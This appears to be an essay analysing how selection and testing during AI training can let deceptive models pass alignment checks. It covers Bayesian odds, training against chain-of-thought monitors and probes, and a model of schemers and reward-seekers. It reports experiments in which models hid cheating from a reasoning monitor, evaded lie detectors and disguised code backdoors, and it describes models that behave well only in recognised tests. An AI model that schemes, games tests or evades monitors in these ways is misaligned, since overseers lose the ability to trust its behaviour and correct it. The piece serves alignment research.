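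### How close real validation comes to random draws

MacDermott concedes that developers don't choose recipes this blindly. They use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott still thinks that much of the process is trying things until something works, and is therefore closer to random draws than to gradient descent. MacDermott adds that overfitting to a validation set is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

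Adaptive overfitting has usually been small, but we can infer little about d from that, because a disguised model exploits a weakness in the test itself and could also pass a fresh version.

A commenter objected that the training ideas are probably not independent. Alignment might be easy, so that most ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first try is still 50% likely to be aligned. But a first failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work, so a model that passes on the second try has only a 10% chance of being aligned, and one that passes on the third has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps going until something passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without a test.

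MacDermott agreed that resampling helps only if some of the ideas work and others don't. An outer loop run by copies of one language model could easily come close to the commenter's case, because the copies tend to converge on similar methods.

The chance that a passing model is aligned also depends on what share of ideas produce aligned models in the first place. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of ideas do, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

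### Understanding that improves the candidates

A published response to MacDermott disputes that developers should always keep such a test out of training. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form

odds after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass, if aligned) / P(pass, if misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and a likelihood ratio of 9 makes them even. Training on the test usually lowers the ratio, but it may also raise the starting odds by producing more aligned models. Which effect is larger depends on the test and the training method.

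The same applies to a directed searcher, whose knowledge may help it find better candidates as well as better disguises. The next table repeats the calculation with d for searchers that start from different shares of aligned candidates.

| Aligned share before the test | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 35% | 16% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 54% | 30% | 20% |
| 30% | 79% | 67% | 43% | 30% |

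A searcher that understands training well enough to triple the aligned share to 30% does better than blind resampling if it disguises fewer than a third of its failures. If it only doubles the share to 20%, it has to disguise fewer than one in seven to do better.

The response illustrates the trade-off with a test that asks a model whether it is aligned. A capable misaligned model would say yes, so the question is useless at the end of training. Early in training, however, a weak model may be unable to lie convincingly. A developer could keep a weak model that answers yes and then train it in a way that favours honest models. This early selection might make the final model more likely to be aligned, even though asking it the question again would not show whether it is.

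Training on a badly chosen test can also make passing it a bad sign. If training penalizes a model for admitting mistakes, a mostly aligned model that reports its small errors may fail, while a deceptive model passes by never admitting anything.

The response recommends that a developer with a good test and enough runs to spare use the test to identify and drop bad training ideas, rather than resample from the same list. The developer is then using directed search to learn about the candidates, not to find weaknesses in the test. This advice is less important when runs are so expensive that the developer may have to accept the first model, because the aligned share then matters more than the test's accuracy.

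### Repairs and disguises

Reworking a failed candidate can also fix it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that when a language-model judge detects misbehaviour, it should describe the problem at several levels of generality. The developer would then turn the description into principles and train the model on them. The essay predicts that hidden misbehaviour would be less common with this method than with penalizing each bad answer.

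With MacDermott's numbers, blind resampling lets through 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models per 1,000, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A searcher that reworks models keeps that chance at about 50% if it adds one genuine repair for every disguised failure, and it does better than blind resampling if repairs outnumber disguised failures.

Experiments described in the same essay suggest that the balance depends on how hard the test is to evade:

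- OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that looked for cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing it there. The monitor could not see the model's actions, though, and the commenter Josh Levy argued that this made hiding the intention easier than solving the task honestly.
- The research group FAR trained models against lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, or with training that kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time.
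- Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. Against one monitor, the model could use its reasoning to make the backdoors harder to spot or to persuade the monitor that they were harmless. It failed to do so when one monitor read the code and another read both the code and the reasoning.

In all three, gradient descent optimized directly against the detector, so the results don't measure d for an agent that only chooses recipes. But they show that MacDermott's 10% depends on assuming the test is easy to get around, because training against a stronger detector sometimes produced honest models.

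### Keeping a second test in reserve

A test the searcher has not optimized for can restore much of the lost evidence. Suppose a second test is as accurate as MacDermott's first and makes errors independent of the first test's. If the searcher has disguised half of its failures on the first test, a model that passes both has a 63% chance of being aligned. If it has disguised all of them, the chance is still back to 50%.

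It is hard to make two tests independent, because a trick that beats the first may also beat the second. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore judges the choice of tests by how correlated their failures are. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on probes, small classifiers that detect signs of misbehaviour in a model's activations. Nanda expects that after training against one fixed probe, developers could probably fit a new one that still works. Refitting the probe every hundred steps would be more dangerous, because it might teach the model to represent the misbehaviour in a form that no such probe can detect.

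The second test also has to stay outside the outer loop, because if an agent reads its results and revises the recipe until a model passes, that test has its own d.

### Which traits survive selection

MacDermott's example treats a model as either aligned or misaligned. In December 2025, Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and coauthors published the behavioral selection model, which is meant to predict what kinds of motivation would survive training and testing.

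The model describes an AI's decisions as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence its actions. For example, some patterns lead the robot in Turner's essay to throw away trash. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected. The outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with, which may be higher, for instance, if it is simple or if early training text encouraged it. A "motivation" here is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result.

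In one example, a coding agent earns reward for passing test cases and for pleasing a reward model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

- The AI pursues reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- The AI pursues a long-term goal and earns reward as a means of reaching deployment, where it can act on that goal. Mallen and coauthors call this a schemer.
- The AI has a patchwork of narrower drives, such as satisfying faulty test cases and flattering the grader, which together earn full reward.

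All three produce the same behaviour in training, so the training score can't distinguish them. The motivation the developer intended may score lower, because disobeying an instruction sometimes raises the score. It can still survive, since training does not find every exploit that would raise the score. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of them.

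Strong selection can also make up for a behavior being rare at first. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied environments do this for reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the environments must be, and the required variety plotted against initial rarity is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

### Testing between training runs

Mallen and coauthors treat the outer loop as a second source of selection, which they call developer iteration. Developers test a trained model, decide whether to deploy it, and change the training if they dislike what they find. These tests can select against models that the training reward favors. For example, developers can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that simply pursues reward accepts and reveals its motive, so such models are no longer the most likely to be deployed.

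A model that pursues deployment would refuse the same offer and pass. Testing may therefore favour either the intended motivation or a competent schemer, depending on how well developers can tell them apart. Schemers can still fail if they misjudge whether they are in a test. Developers who keep adjusting the training after repeated tests may also end up training on something close to the tests. The model could then learn to behave well only in tests, or to recognize tests better. Mallen and coauthors think this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

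This limits the protection blind resampling gives. MacDermott's argument rules out disguises added by the searcher, but the candidates may already be disguised. If half of the misaligned models recognized the test and always passed it, 495 misaligned models would pass along with the 90 aligned ones, and a model that passed would have only a 15% chance of being aligned, even with a d of 0.

Selection in the wrong environment can remove the trait that developers want. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In the paper's example, the environment rewards the same choice for every copy in a given generation, the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only rewarded copies reproduce. If every copy always chooses the task, the lineage dies out the first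 time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule.

In a sandbox that rewards only the task, however, the first lineage always succeeds and the second succeeds only 80% of the time. Selecting on that score keeps the first lineage, which will fail outside the sandbox. Brennan and colleagues also find that later training in such a sandbox can undo what an agent has learned about conduct, though this takes longer the more experience the agent has had with the rule.

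### A selector that anticipates the results

The behavioral selection model mostly describes filtering, in which a pattern appears, influences behaviour, and then gains or loses influence depending on the consequences. A selector that can predict those consequences changes this process in several ways.

A directed selector can introduce a pattern that would never have appeared on its own, for example by writing training data that demonstrates it. It can also reject a pattern before any model has it. In Brennan and colleagues' example, a filter reveals that the rule matters only after a lineage has died out, whereas a developer who expects the rule to matter can include it in the test from the start.

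Whether this leads to better models depends on whether the selector also predicts behaviour after deployment and cares about it. Either way, the selector's forecasts partly determine the finished model's traits, so mistakes in those forecasts can shape the model too.

Mallen and coauthors discuss a mild form of this anticipation. A developer may want an AI to advance a project whose results will take years to appear. The developer can't measure those results in time, so they reward steps that seem likely to produce them. A motivation to advance the project then earns reward because the developer designed the feedback that way, even though the project's eventual success has no effect on training. Mallen and coauthors also warn that their model may stop being useful if huge amounts of AI labour go into shaping new AIs in fine detail, since selection on behaviour would then explain much less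 of the result.

In a later clarification, Mallen stressed that motivations matter because AIs that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment. An AI that exploits a faulty test because it generally pursues reward might look for new ways to get reward when it has more options, while one that learned the exploit as a narrow habit probably would not.

Mallen also regretted not emphasizing what the model leaves out, most importantly reflection. An AI's own deliberation about its goals might be the main cause of its motivations. Mallen expects culture to matter too, as it does for people, once AIs can keep stable memories, learn on the job and communicate better with other copies. Their motivations could then change after the developer's last test.
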